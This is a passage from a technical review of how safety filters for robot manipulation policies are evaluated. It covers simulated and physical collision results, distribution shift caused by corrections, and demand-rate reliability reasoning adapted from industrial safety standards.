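A collision with the filter on may result from wrong information about the obstacle, a part of the arm that the filter ignores, or a command that the controller carried out differently. Agarwal separated some of these causes by giving the filter progressively worse information in the condition where the obstacle moves 300 millimetres away:

| Information about the obstacle | Collisions |
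|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% |
| Exact shape and movement | 18.4% |
| Shape from cameras, exact movement | 20.2% |
| Shape and movement from cameras | 22.4% |
| Shape from cameras, position fixed at the start | 30.3% |

Errors in perception account for only about 4 of the 22.4 percentage points. The other 18.4 remain even when the filter is given the obstacle's exact position. The last row also used a less accurate description of the object, so its difference from the row above isn't due to tracking alone. As with other layers, the split between shape and movement could change if the errors were introduced in a different order.

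Some of the remaining collisions must come from the arm. In the stationary scenes, guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the hand reduced collisions from 31.3% to 25.2% with camera information, and from 21.9% to 14.4% with exact information. The elbow and upper arm were still unprotected. A seven-joint arm can also produce the same hand movement in many ways. Agarwal's filter assumes the one with the smallest joint speeds, but the simulator's controller may use another, so the forearm can hit an obstacle even when the command satisfied every condition.

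Aggregate rates can also hide cases where the filter protects the wrong object. In 6 of the 624 episodes, the vision-language model gave a plausible but incorrect name, and the filter protected a different object. The overall collision rate was the same as with the correct name.

What the filter does when it finds no solution also matters. Park and colleagues stop the hand, while Agarwal's software executes the policy's original action and logs that it did so. Without that log entry, a program that compares the filter's input and output would count the most difficult steps as ones that needed no correction.

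Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators*, use a similar rule deliberately. Their filter predicts how moving water will carry an object, using a learned model that may be wrong. If the correction it calculates is larger than a threshold β, the filter discards it and keeps the original command:

- Correction of β or less: execute the corrected command.
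- Correction larger than β: execute the original command.

Suppose β is 0.5. A command that needs a correction of 0.4 gets all of it, while one that needs 0.6 gets none. This rule prevents a bad prediction from causing a violent movement, but it also lets through the commands that the filter rates as furthest from safe. No correction in the log would exceed 0.5, however extreme the proposed commands were.

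Li and colleagues report that their filter raised the share of safe trajectories by up to 22%. That result isn't comparable with the others in this section because the commands came from a hand-written controller with random noise instead of a learned policy. Also, in one of the two tasks, "safe" meant that a floating cube was inside its target area, so the figure measures task progress more than avoidance of harm.

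### Results from physical robots

Tests on real robots are much smaller and involve different hazards. Several use diffusion policies, which are imitation-learned networks that gradually refine random noise into actions. The hazard in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) was spilling sweets from an open bag. The table counts an episode as unsafe if the constraint was broken at any point.

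| Study and policy | Hazard | Episodes per condition | Unsafe, filter off | Unsafe, filter on | Task success, off and on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, average of four tests | Moving too fast near a person | 30 per test | 100% | 0% | 79%, 80% |
| Huang and colleagues, π0.5, sponge task | Hitting an obstacle in the path | 20 | 100% | 0% | 30%, 5% |
| Huang and colleagues, GR00T N1.5, sponge task | Hitting an obstacle in the path | 20 | 100% | 0% | 35%, 40% |
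| Agarwal, π0.5 | Touching a moving bottle or box | 16 | 69% | 19% | 81%, 69% |
| Nakamura and colleagues, weak diffusion policy | Spilling sweets | 15 | 73% | 27% | – |
| Nakamura and colleagues, strong diffusion policy | Spilling sweets | 15 | 7% | 7% | – |

The 100% in the first row doesn't mean that the robot hit someone in every episode. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* calculates the regions that the robot and the person could reach, allowing for sensor delays, measurement errors and how fast people move. When the robot sorted blocks beside a person, it counted as unsafe if it kept moving while these regions overlapped. When it took a block from someone's hand or fed them with a fork, it could make contact, but only below an energy limit, which was 0.001 joules near the eye.

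Without the filter, the robots were in an unsafe state 56% of the time on average, ranging from 32% to 85% across individual tests, and every episode contained at least one violation. These results show that the demonstrations hadn't taught the policies to slow down near people, but they don't measure how many injuries would have occurred. The filter enforces the same condition that the study uses for scoring, so the absence of violations with the filter on mainly shows that the filter worked.

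Huang and colleagues placed an obstacle on the direct path to the goal in every episode, whereas the demonstrations contained obstacles only to the side. This made the unfiltered policy almost certain to fail. A robot that meets blocked paths less often would have a lower failure rate.

The sweets experiment comes closest to showing how well a filter-on test can distinguish policies. Nakamura and colleagues trained the weak policy on 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed from the inside so that nothing fell out. Like an agent trained behind a filter, this policy learned from unsafe actions without their consequences. The strong policy learned from 100 demonstrations of a secure grip.

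With the filter off, the weak policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 episodes and the strong one in 1. With the filter on, the counts were 4 and 1, and three of the weak policy's 4 spills involved only one sweet each. The filter therefore reduced a large difference between the policies to one too small to detect reliably in 15 episodes. Some difference remained because the filter didn't prevent every spill.

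### How corrections lead to unfamiliar states

A policy trained on demonstrations learns which action people took in each recorded situation. If the demonstrators always moved the hand straight to a basket, the training data cover only a narrow band of hand positions and the camera images seen from there. A filter that pushes the hand up and over an obstacle takes it outside this band, a problem called distribution shift. The network still produces an action, but its training gives no reason to expect that action to be sensible. Hu and colleagues saw this when their filter lifted the arm to heights that were rare in the training data. The policy then sometimes behaved erratically and never got back to its goal.

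Planning in chunks makes this worse. The version of π0.5 in Agarwal's tests planned ten actions at a time, so it could take up to half a second to respond to a correction. The share of stationary-obstacle episodes in which the robot avoided the obstacle but failed its task rose from 1.5% without a filter to 21.9% with one covering the hand, wrist and forearm.

The effect depends strongly on how the filter intervenes. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* compared two filters on the block-sorting task. One used a control barrier function and pushed the arm away from the person. The other converted the policy's whole action chunk into a trajectory and repeatedly checked whether the robot could follow it a little further and still stop in time. If it couldn't, the robot braked along the same path and continued once the way was clear. Task success was 77% without a filter, 43% with the barrier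 function, and 80% with braking.

Braking changes when the robot reaches each position but not which positions it visits. These policies also received only camera images and joint angles, not speeds, so their inputs were much the same whether the robot moved slowly or quickly. Preserving the path also helps with attribution, because the executed path still shows where the policy was directing the robot, at least up to the point where the robot stopped.

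A simulated version of the comparison included runs of the policy with its ordinary controller and, as an unusually useful control, runs of the complete system with braking disabled. Each condition had 100 episodes for each of three tasks.

| System | Average task success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary controller | 91% |
| New trajectory planner, braking disabled | 70% |
| New trajectory planner, braking enabled | 69% |
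| Control barrier function | 4% |

Braking caused almost none of the 22-percentage-point drop between the first and third rows. Nearly all of it was already there with braking disabled, so comparing only those two rows would overstate the safety filter's effect. The researchers think the loss without braking came from converting hand movements into joint movements, although the two set-ups also differed in how many actions they executed before planning again. The large gap between the ordinary controller and the barrier function also includes the effect of this conversion.

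However, braking can't get a robot past an object that stays in its way. In Huang and colleagues' tasks, the hand had to go around the obstacle, so they changed the demonstrations instead of relying on a filter that only slowed the hand.

Their argument compares three distributions of states. Let p₀ describe the ordinary demonstrations, p_ν a more varied set, and p_S the states the robot visits with the filter on. They measure the mismatch between two distributions as

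TV(p₀, p_S) = ∫ |p₀(s) − p_S(s)| ds

This is 0 if the two are identical and 2 if they have no states in common. If a fraction β of the training data comes from the varied set, the mismatch for the combined data is at most

(1 − β) TV(p₀, p_S) + β TV(p_ν, p_S)

The combined data therefore match the filtered states better than the ordinary set alone whenever the varied set is closer to those states. In the experiments, 150 of 200 demonstrations were varied, so β was 0.75. If the mismatch were, for example, 1.2 for the ordinary set and 0.6 for the varied set, the combined mismatch would be at most 0.75.

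The proof assumes that p_S stays fixed. In practice, retraining the policy changes p_S, because the new policy proposes different actions, triggers different corrections and visits different states. A closer match also doesn't guarantee that the policy will succeed, so experiments are needed to show whether the approach works.

Huang and colleagues compared two kinds of varied demonstration. In one, people took curved or sideways paths with no obstacle present. In the other, they moved over or around an obstacle that blocked the direct path. These are the results for π0.5 on the sponge task, with 20 episodes per condition:

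| Additional demonstrations | No collision, filter on | Success without collision, filter on | No collision, filter off | No collision, filter off, unfamiliar obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths | 100% | 5% | 0% | – |
| Varied paths, no obstacle | 100% | 65% | 80% | 50% |
| Paths around obstacles | 100% | 75% | 65% | 35% |

More varied demonstrations made the policy much better at finishing the task after a correction. The improvement was also large with only 50 additional demonstrations, when success was 50% or 60%. Skills also carried over between tasks. Training on 100 obstacle-avoiding demonstrations of the sponge task and 100 direct demonstrations of closing a drawer led to 65% success on the drawer task, compared with 5% for direct demonstrations only.

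The table shows the same safety result for all three policies with the filter on, but the first differs from the other two with it off. The other two avoided a collision in 16 and 13 of 20 episodes, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.48 in Fisher's exact test). The policy that had practised avoiding obstacles wasn't noticeably safer without the filter than the one that had only learned several routes.

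The policy may therefore have avoided some of the collisions by luck. A policy trained on curved paths may miss the obstacle simply because it takes a curved path, without reacting to the obstacle. Repeating the episodes in a simulator with the obstacle removed would help to settle this. If the arm took the same path with and without the obstacle, the policy's safety would depend on where the obstacle stands, which would fit the drop from 80% to 50% with unfamiliar obstacles.

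Filtered robots can fail their tasks for reasons other than distribution shift. On SafeLIBERO's long tasks, Hu and colleagues' filter reduced success from 54.3% to 46.3%, and Park and colleagues' filter reduced it from 52.8% to 42.0% across the two stationary obstacle positions. For comparison, Park and colleagues also tested an idealised filter that guarded a single obstacle with a known position, and it slightly raised success on the same tasks, to 54.3%. Their main filter guards many more objects, sometimes including the target, so part of the drop in success may come from blocking movements the robot needed.

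### What the published results allow us to attribute

All of these studies include filter-off episodes, so they can show how often the policy breaks a constraint without the filter. They differ in how closely the filter-on and filter-off conditions match and in what they record about the filter's corrections.

| Study | Match between filter on and off | Intervention rate in the main results |
|---|---|---|
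| Agarwal, simulation | Same starting states and policy seed | About a quarter of steps |
| Hu and colleagues | Same benchmark conditions, seeds not specified | None |
| Park and colleagues | Same tasks, seeds not specified | None |
| *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, physical robot | Same tasks, but the person moves anew each time | None |
| Huang and colleagues | Same types of obstacle layout, seeds not specified | None |
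| Nakamura and colleagues, physical robot | Same bag-lifting task, missed grasps excluded | None |

Only Agarwal's simulations clearly have the matched pairs needed for the two-by-two table of prevented and filter-caused violations. The paper uses these pairs in its statistical tests, first averaging the differences within each scene because episodes from the same scene resemble each other and treating them as independent would exaggerate the evidence. However, it reports only totals, not the counts for the table's four cells.

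The totals for the six conditions still limit how often the filter could have prevented or caused a collision. On average, it prevented one in at least 38% and at most 63% of episodes, and caused one in at least 0% and at most 24%. The upper limits seem unlikely, but only the episode records could give the exact numbers.

The one published intervention rate is hard to interpret as a property of the policy. Agarwal also ran a faster version of π0.5 that used fewer computation steps per action. With the filter on, its task success was about 4 percentage points lower in the condition where the obstacle moves 300 millimetres away, but the filter still corrected about a quarter of the control steps. Agarwal concludes that scene geometry, more than the policy version, determines how often this filter acts.

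Nakamura and colleagues counted only episodes in which the robot had grasped the bag, which makes sense for a study of spills. But if the filter changed how often the robot missed the bag, the episodes counted with the filter on and off would include different kinds of attempt. The filter might then have prevented fewer spills than the fall from 11 to 4 suggests, because some risky attempts might have ended before the bag left the table.

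## When does the policy's own risk matter if the protective layers work?

Engineers who agree on how to count raw violations can still disagree about whether the count should influence a decision. One position is that the policy and its filter should be scored together, because they operate together and only executed motion can hurt anyone. A team that penalizes a policy for proposals the filter always corrects might reject the policy that works best with that filter, such as one trained to let the filter enforce a speed limit. Oh and colleagues' advice to deploy a policy with the filter it trained with fits this view.

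A safety guarantee lists the conditions under which a particular kind of failure won't happen. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. Critics sometimes object that no filter makes a robot absolutely safe, but Hsu and colleagues reply that safety guarantees are never claims of absolute safety. On this view, the engineer's job is to keep the robot within the domain.

The opposing position is that robots often operate outside the conditions in which the protective layers work, and that the policy's own risk then determines how much harm follows. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) points out that most filters assume someone has already identified the relevant hazards and constraints. Engineers also have to translate broad protections into physical limits. "Don't scald anyone" might become a limit on how far a robot tilts a pan near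 people. The filter also needs a safe fallback for when the robot can't continue the task safely.

Both sides want to prevent executed violations, but they disagree about how much a test of the combined system reveals about those violations. How much it reveals depends largely on how rare they are.

### Demand rate and layer failure

Factories and chemical plants have long faced a similar problem with emergency shutdown systems. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, separates how often a system has to act from how often it fails to do so. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* describes a demand as an event that requires a safety system to bring the equipment to a safe state.

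For a robot, a demand is an occasion when harm would follow unless a protective layer acted. Corrections of harmless proposals therefore don't count, and a series of interventions that prevents one collision counts as one demand. The branch count described earlier estimates the number of demands.

Harm requires a demand and a failure to meet it. If d is the number of demands per episode and q is the probability that the layers fail on a demand, the harm rate is

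h = d × q

Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reproduces guidance on the standard, gives the same formula for systems that rarely have to act.

Suppose policy P makes one demand per 100 episodes, policy Q makes one per 10,000, and the filter misses one demand in 1,000 for both:

| | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 1 in 100,000 episodes | 1 in 10 million episodes |
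| Expected demands in 1,000 episodes | 10 | 0.1 |
| Chance of any harm in 1,000 episodes | 1% | 0.01% |
| Testing time per expected harm, at one minute per episode | 69 days | 19 years |

A test of 1,000 episodes will almost certainly show no harm for either policy. It should contain about ten demands for P and probably none for Q, so engineers can tell the policies apart by checking which interventions prevented harm.

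Measures of a filter's benefit can obscure this difference, because a large benefit may just mean that the policy was dangerous. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes two measures that are useful together: "safety gain", the improvement over the system without its monitor, and "residual hazard", the danger that remains compared with an ideal system. Per 100,000 episodes, the filter prevents 999 harms for P and about 10 for Q. Its safety gain is a hundred times larger with P, but so is the residual hazard.

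### When the filter itself stops working

The value of q may not distinguish a working filter that misjudges a hazard from a filter that stopped working before the demand arrived. In the second case, every demand gets through until someone notices.

This is one reason IEC 61508 treats frequent and rare demands differently. According to Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation And High Demand Or Continuous Mode Of Operation?*, a system is in low-demand mode if demands occur at most once a year and at most twice as often as tests for hidden faults. Otherwise, it is in high-demand or continuous mode.

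A robot that runs 20 episodes a day completes 7,300 a year. Policy P would place 73 demands a year on the filter, and Q would place 0.73. The same filter would therefore be in high-demand mode with P and, if it is tested regularly, in low-demand mode with Q.

Suppose the filter silently stops working once a year on average, and each fault is repaired after a monthly test or the first accident reveals it. A fault that causes no accident lasts half a month on average, so the filter is out of action about 4% of the time. This leads to about 0.03 harms a year with Q and about 0.8 with P. Multiplying P's 73 demands a year by 4% would give three harms a year, which is too high because each fault can cause only one accident before it is repaired, so harms can average no more than one a year.

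For high-demand systems, Lundteigen and Rausand therefore treat the rate of dangerous failures as an upper limit on the rate of hazardous events. In the example, the ratio of P's harm to Q's falls from 100 to almost 30. Engineers could reduce P's harm from this kind of fault by making the filter more reliable or having the robot stop as soon as the filter stops working.

### Why the filter's failure rate depends on the policy

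The formula h = d × q holds if q describes the demands that this policy makes in these surroundings. Measuring q with one policy and multiplying it by the demand rate of another can give the wrong h. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) call this shortcut "illusory" in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, where they test it with a simulated car.

A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor detected obstacles with a laser scanner and braked. The researchers saved the network at five stages of its training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed the recorded driving and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before each crash. The share of crashes the monitor prevented, called its coverage, is 1 − q.

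| Traffic | Version of the network | Crashes per km, monitor off | Coverage | Crashes per km, monitor on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when it drove alone, but 18% more often with the monitor on. Further training had mostly removed the kinds of crash that the monitor could prevent. Combining the fifth version's crash rate with the second version's coverage would give a predicted average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across four traffic settings, 39% below the actual average of 0.174.

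This result supports scoring the combined system, because the policy with fewer demands produced the more dangerous car. However, the car was so immature that even the best version crashed every few kilometres. The study covered only one sequence of training, and its design didn't allow the monitor to cause crashes. Terrosi and colleagues present the reversal as proof that it can happen, but they don't estimate how common it is.

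VLA policies show a similar dependence. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, tested a filter that uses an exact copy of the simulator to predict the results of a policy's next ten actions. If the prediction contains a violation, the filter tries 15 alternative plans from the same policy. If all of those are unsafe, it tries lifting the arm straight up or away from the nearest object. An episode counted as unsafe if, for example, the robot pushed an unrelated object by more than 5 millimetres or pressed on something with more than 200 newtons.

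On the LIBERO-10 tasks, π0.5 had 59 unsafe episodes out of 200 without the filter, and the filter made 50 of them safe. Another policy, π0-FAST, had 298 unsafe episodes out of 500, and the filter made 122 of them safe. The filter failed to fix 15% of π0.5's unsafe episodes and 59% of π0-FAST's, although it predicted the simulated motion exactly for both.

One likely reason is that the filter mostly chooses among the policy's own plans. At 44% of the decisions where π0.5's original plan was unsafe, none of the plans in a larger sample of 64 was safe. Each of the weaker policy's unsafe episodes may also have contained more hazards, all of which the filter had to handle to make the episode safe.

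### What the layers share

A second layer multiplies the protection only if its failures are unrelated to those of the first. For two layers,

q = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first failed)

If two protective layers each fail on one demand in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on one demand in a million. If a camera fault also disables both on one demand in 10,000, the combined failure probability rises to about 101 in a million, almost all of it from the camera fault.

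Layer-of-protection analysis, a method from the process industries, therefore normally gives a layer no credit for reducing risk unless the layer is independent of the other layers and of whatever caused the demand. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* describes this rule and considers it too pessimistic for layers that are only partly dependent, since they still prevent some accidents.

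If the policy and the filter use the same camera, a single fault can make the policy act unsafely and stop the filter from correcting it. If the image froze in one episode in 10,000 and the robot then always hit something, each policy would cause 10 more harms per 100,000 episodes. P's total would rise from 1 to about 11 and Q's from 0.01 to about 10, so Q's hundredfold advantage would almost disappear. Filter-off tests wouldn't reveal this unless they included frozen images. Fixing the camera would prevent far more harm than replacing P with Q.

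A world model is a network that compresses observations into a list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts how the latent changes after each action. In the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, a planner used such a model to choose pushes for a ball, and one of the filters took the same latent as input. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in a block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other.

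The filter on the shared latent produced the same output for both scenes in every pair, rejecting both pushes in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. The block was visible in the camera image, but the latent didn't preserve it. Overall, this filter missed 1.8% of hazards, close to its 2% target, but it missed 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. A filter with a separate image encoder, trained only to predict safety, missed 2.9% of the block hazards.

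The planner also chose its actions from a latent that didn't include the block, so the actions it proposed may well include many of the hazardous ones that the filter misses. Mootz and colleagues calibrated the 2% target on random actions, and they leave extending it to the planner's proposals for future work.

Other filters depend on the policy to different degrees. Park and colleagues' attention-based filter can go wrong when the policy does, whereas the geometric rules of Cao, Song and colleagues don't use the policy's internal signals. The policy still affects which types of demand those rules face, as it did for the simulated car and its separate laser scanner.

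A policy that keeps pushing against the filter's limit gives the filter more opportunities to fail. At 20 actions a second, the filter would have to make 200 correct decisions during ten seconds of the jittering that Tabbara and colleagues observed. If it had an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of a dangerous error on each decision, it would fail in about 0.2% of such encounters, compared with 0.001% of encounters that needed only one correction.

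Treating each encounter as one demand therefore requires a different q for each. The simple formula in Lundteigen and Rausand explicitly leaves out how long a demand lasts. Repetition matters less if the error is constant, such as a wrong obstacle position, because the first decision then largely determines the rest.

### Safety filters with wrong world models

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) studied filters that learn what is safe from a world model's predictions. Such a filter estimates a safety value V for the predicted next state and switches to a fallback policy when V is too low. V is negative if failure is unavoidable. When the world model wrongly predicts that a dangerous action will end well, V can be too high and the filter may intervene too late.

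The first test used a simple simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast in a slippery area as it had in the training data. Two existing filters had methods for detecting an unreliable model, but neither responded in time to prevent a collision:

- One compared the predictions of several networks and treated disagreement as a warning. The networks continued to agree with each other, although their predictions were wrong.
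- The other checked whether its safety estimates were consistent with each other. They were, because the filter had learned them from the same incorrect model.

Several networks that agree may look like independent confirmation, but here they shared a blind spot.

Cao and Bansal instead measure the error after each action. If ẑ is the latent that the model predicted and z is the one inferred from the next observation, the error is ‖z − ẑ‖. Recent errors determine a radius r, and the filter uses the worst safety value within that distance of its next prediction:

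V_worst = min V(z′) over all z′ with ‖z′ − ẑ_next‖ ≤ r

Large errors increase r, up to a fixed maximum, and a larger r makes the filter more cautious. In the slippery area, this filter intervened early enough to steer the car away from the obstacle.

In a second simulation, a Franka arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The type of filter that Nakamura and colleagues introduced doesn't adjust to prediction errors, and ordinary errors were enough to make it intervene only after the vase had tilted too far to recover. An intervention log would record a correction at that step, although the filter had already failed to meet the demand. To measure q, engineers have to check whether each intervention came in time.

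The researchers also tested four filters on a physical arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed 60 recorded action sequences that missed the bin and 60 that succeeded, 480 runs in total. In ordinary conditions, all four filters rescued a significant number of the failing sequences. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, two of the existing filters mostly failed to help. When the world model received images ten steps (about two thirds of a second) old, the best existing filter rescued half as many sequences as the new one.

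Every filter received the same recorded actions, so these results compare q with the demands held constant. But the replays can't show how a policy would respond to a correction. In the vase simulation, one existing filter had the fewest failures when the researchers made the world model less accurate, but it often stopped the robot from finishing. The image delay affected only the filter's world model, whereas in a robot whose policy uses the same camera, old images would probably increase the number of demands too.

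The new filter's mathematical guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds r, not how often the robot causes harm. With the settings for the physical arm and an episode of T steps, the error exceeds r on at most 45% + 17/T of steps, with at least 75% probability. For 100 steps, the limit is 62%. The guarantee also assumes that new episodes resemble the calibration data, which may not be true after the filter intervenes. Cao and Bansal state that their method provides no formal safety guarantee.

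Small measurement errors can remove much of a simulator-based filter's safety benefit, even when the physics is exact. Bolla added random errors to the object positions the filter received. A typical error of 3.2 millimetres removed 70% of this benefit for π0.5 on one set of tasks and 34% on another. The filter did worse with positions that a network estimated from images than with random errors of a similar typical size, partly because some of the network's errors were much larger. At a quarter of decisions, the network's estimates made the simulation start with a constraint already broken, so the filter couldn't detect a new violation of that constraint.

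### Decisions that depend on raw risk

If the policy, filter and surroundings stay the same, and a test is long enough to measure harm directly, the test result for the policy and filter together is enough to decide whether to use the robot. The policy's own risk becomes important when any of these conditions doesn't hold.

**A new robot or filter.** Before anyone has measured how often a new filter fails, the demand rate is the harm rate to expect if the filter doesn't work at all. This is one harm per 100 episodes for P and one per 10,000 for Q. Existing filters can also get worse. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists outdated monitors, whose sensors have degraded or surroundings have changed, among the problems that can undermine a safety argument. If a fault leaves the filter off in 1% of episodes, the harm rate rises elevenfold for both policies, to about 1 in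 9,000 episodes for P and 1 in 900,000 for Q. A team might accept Q's rate while it repairs the fault, but not P's.

A policy's own risk can change when it moves to new surroundings. When Terrosi and colleagues doubled the numbers of pedestrians and vehicles, the fifth version of their network crashed 0.55 times per kilometre without the monitor, up from 0.29. The monitor's coverage hardly changed, at 60% compared with 57%. Most of the increase in crashes with the monitor on therefore came from additional demands, which the team could have found by testing the policy alone. A demand rate measured in the old surroundings would have been too low, so the policy needs a new filter-off test after a move.

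**A comparison of two policies.** Q is the better choice over P if both make similar kinds of demand. If the kinds differ, engineers need a separate demand rate d_j and failure probability q_j for each kind:

h = Σ_j d_j q_j

Suppose policy R makes ten demands on the filter per 10,000 episodes, all involving ordinary objects, and the filter misses one in 1,000 of these demands. Policy S makes one demand per 10,000 episodes, but always near glass, where the filter misses one in five. R would cause one harm per million episodes and S would cause 20. A filter-on test of 1,000 episodes would probably show no harm from either policy, and a count of demands alone would make S look safer.

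To find the difference, engineers can run many branch rollouts from the start of each demand with the filter left on. This takes far fewer simulations than waiting for accidents in complete episodes, but it works only if the simulator reproduces the filter's errors, which requires simulating how glass looks to its camera. Engineers could also use the results to decide what to fix. Halving the filter's miss rate near glass would prevent ten of S's 20 expected harms per million episodes, while halving it for ordinary objects would prevent none.
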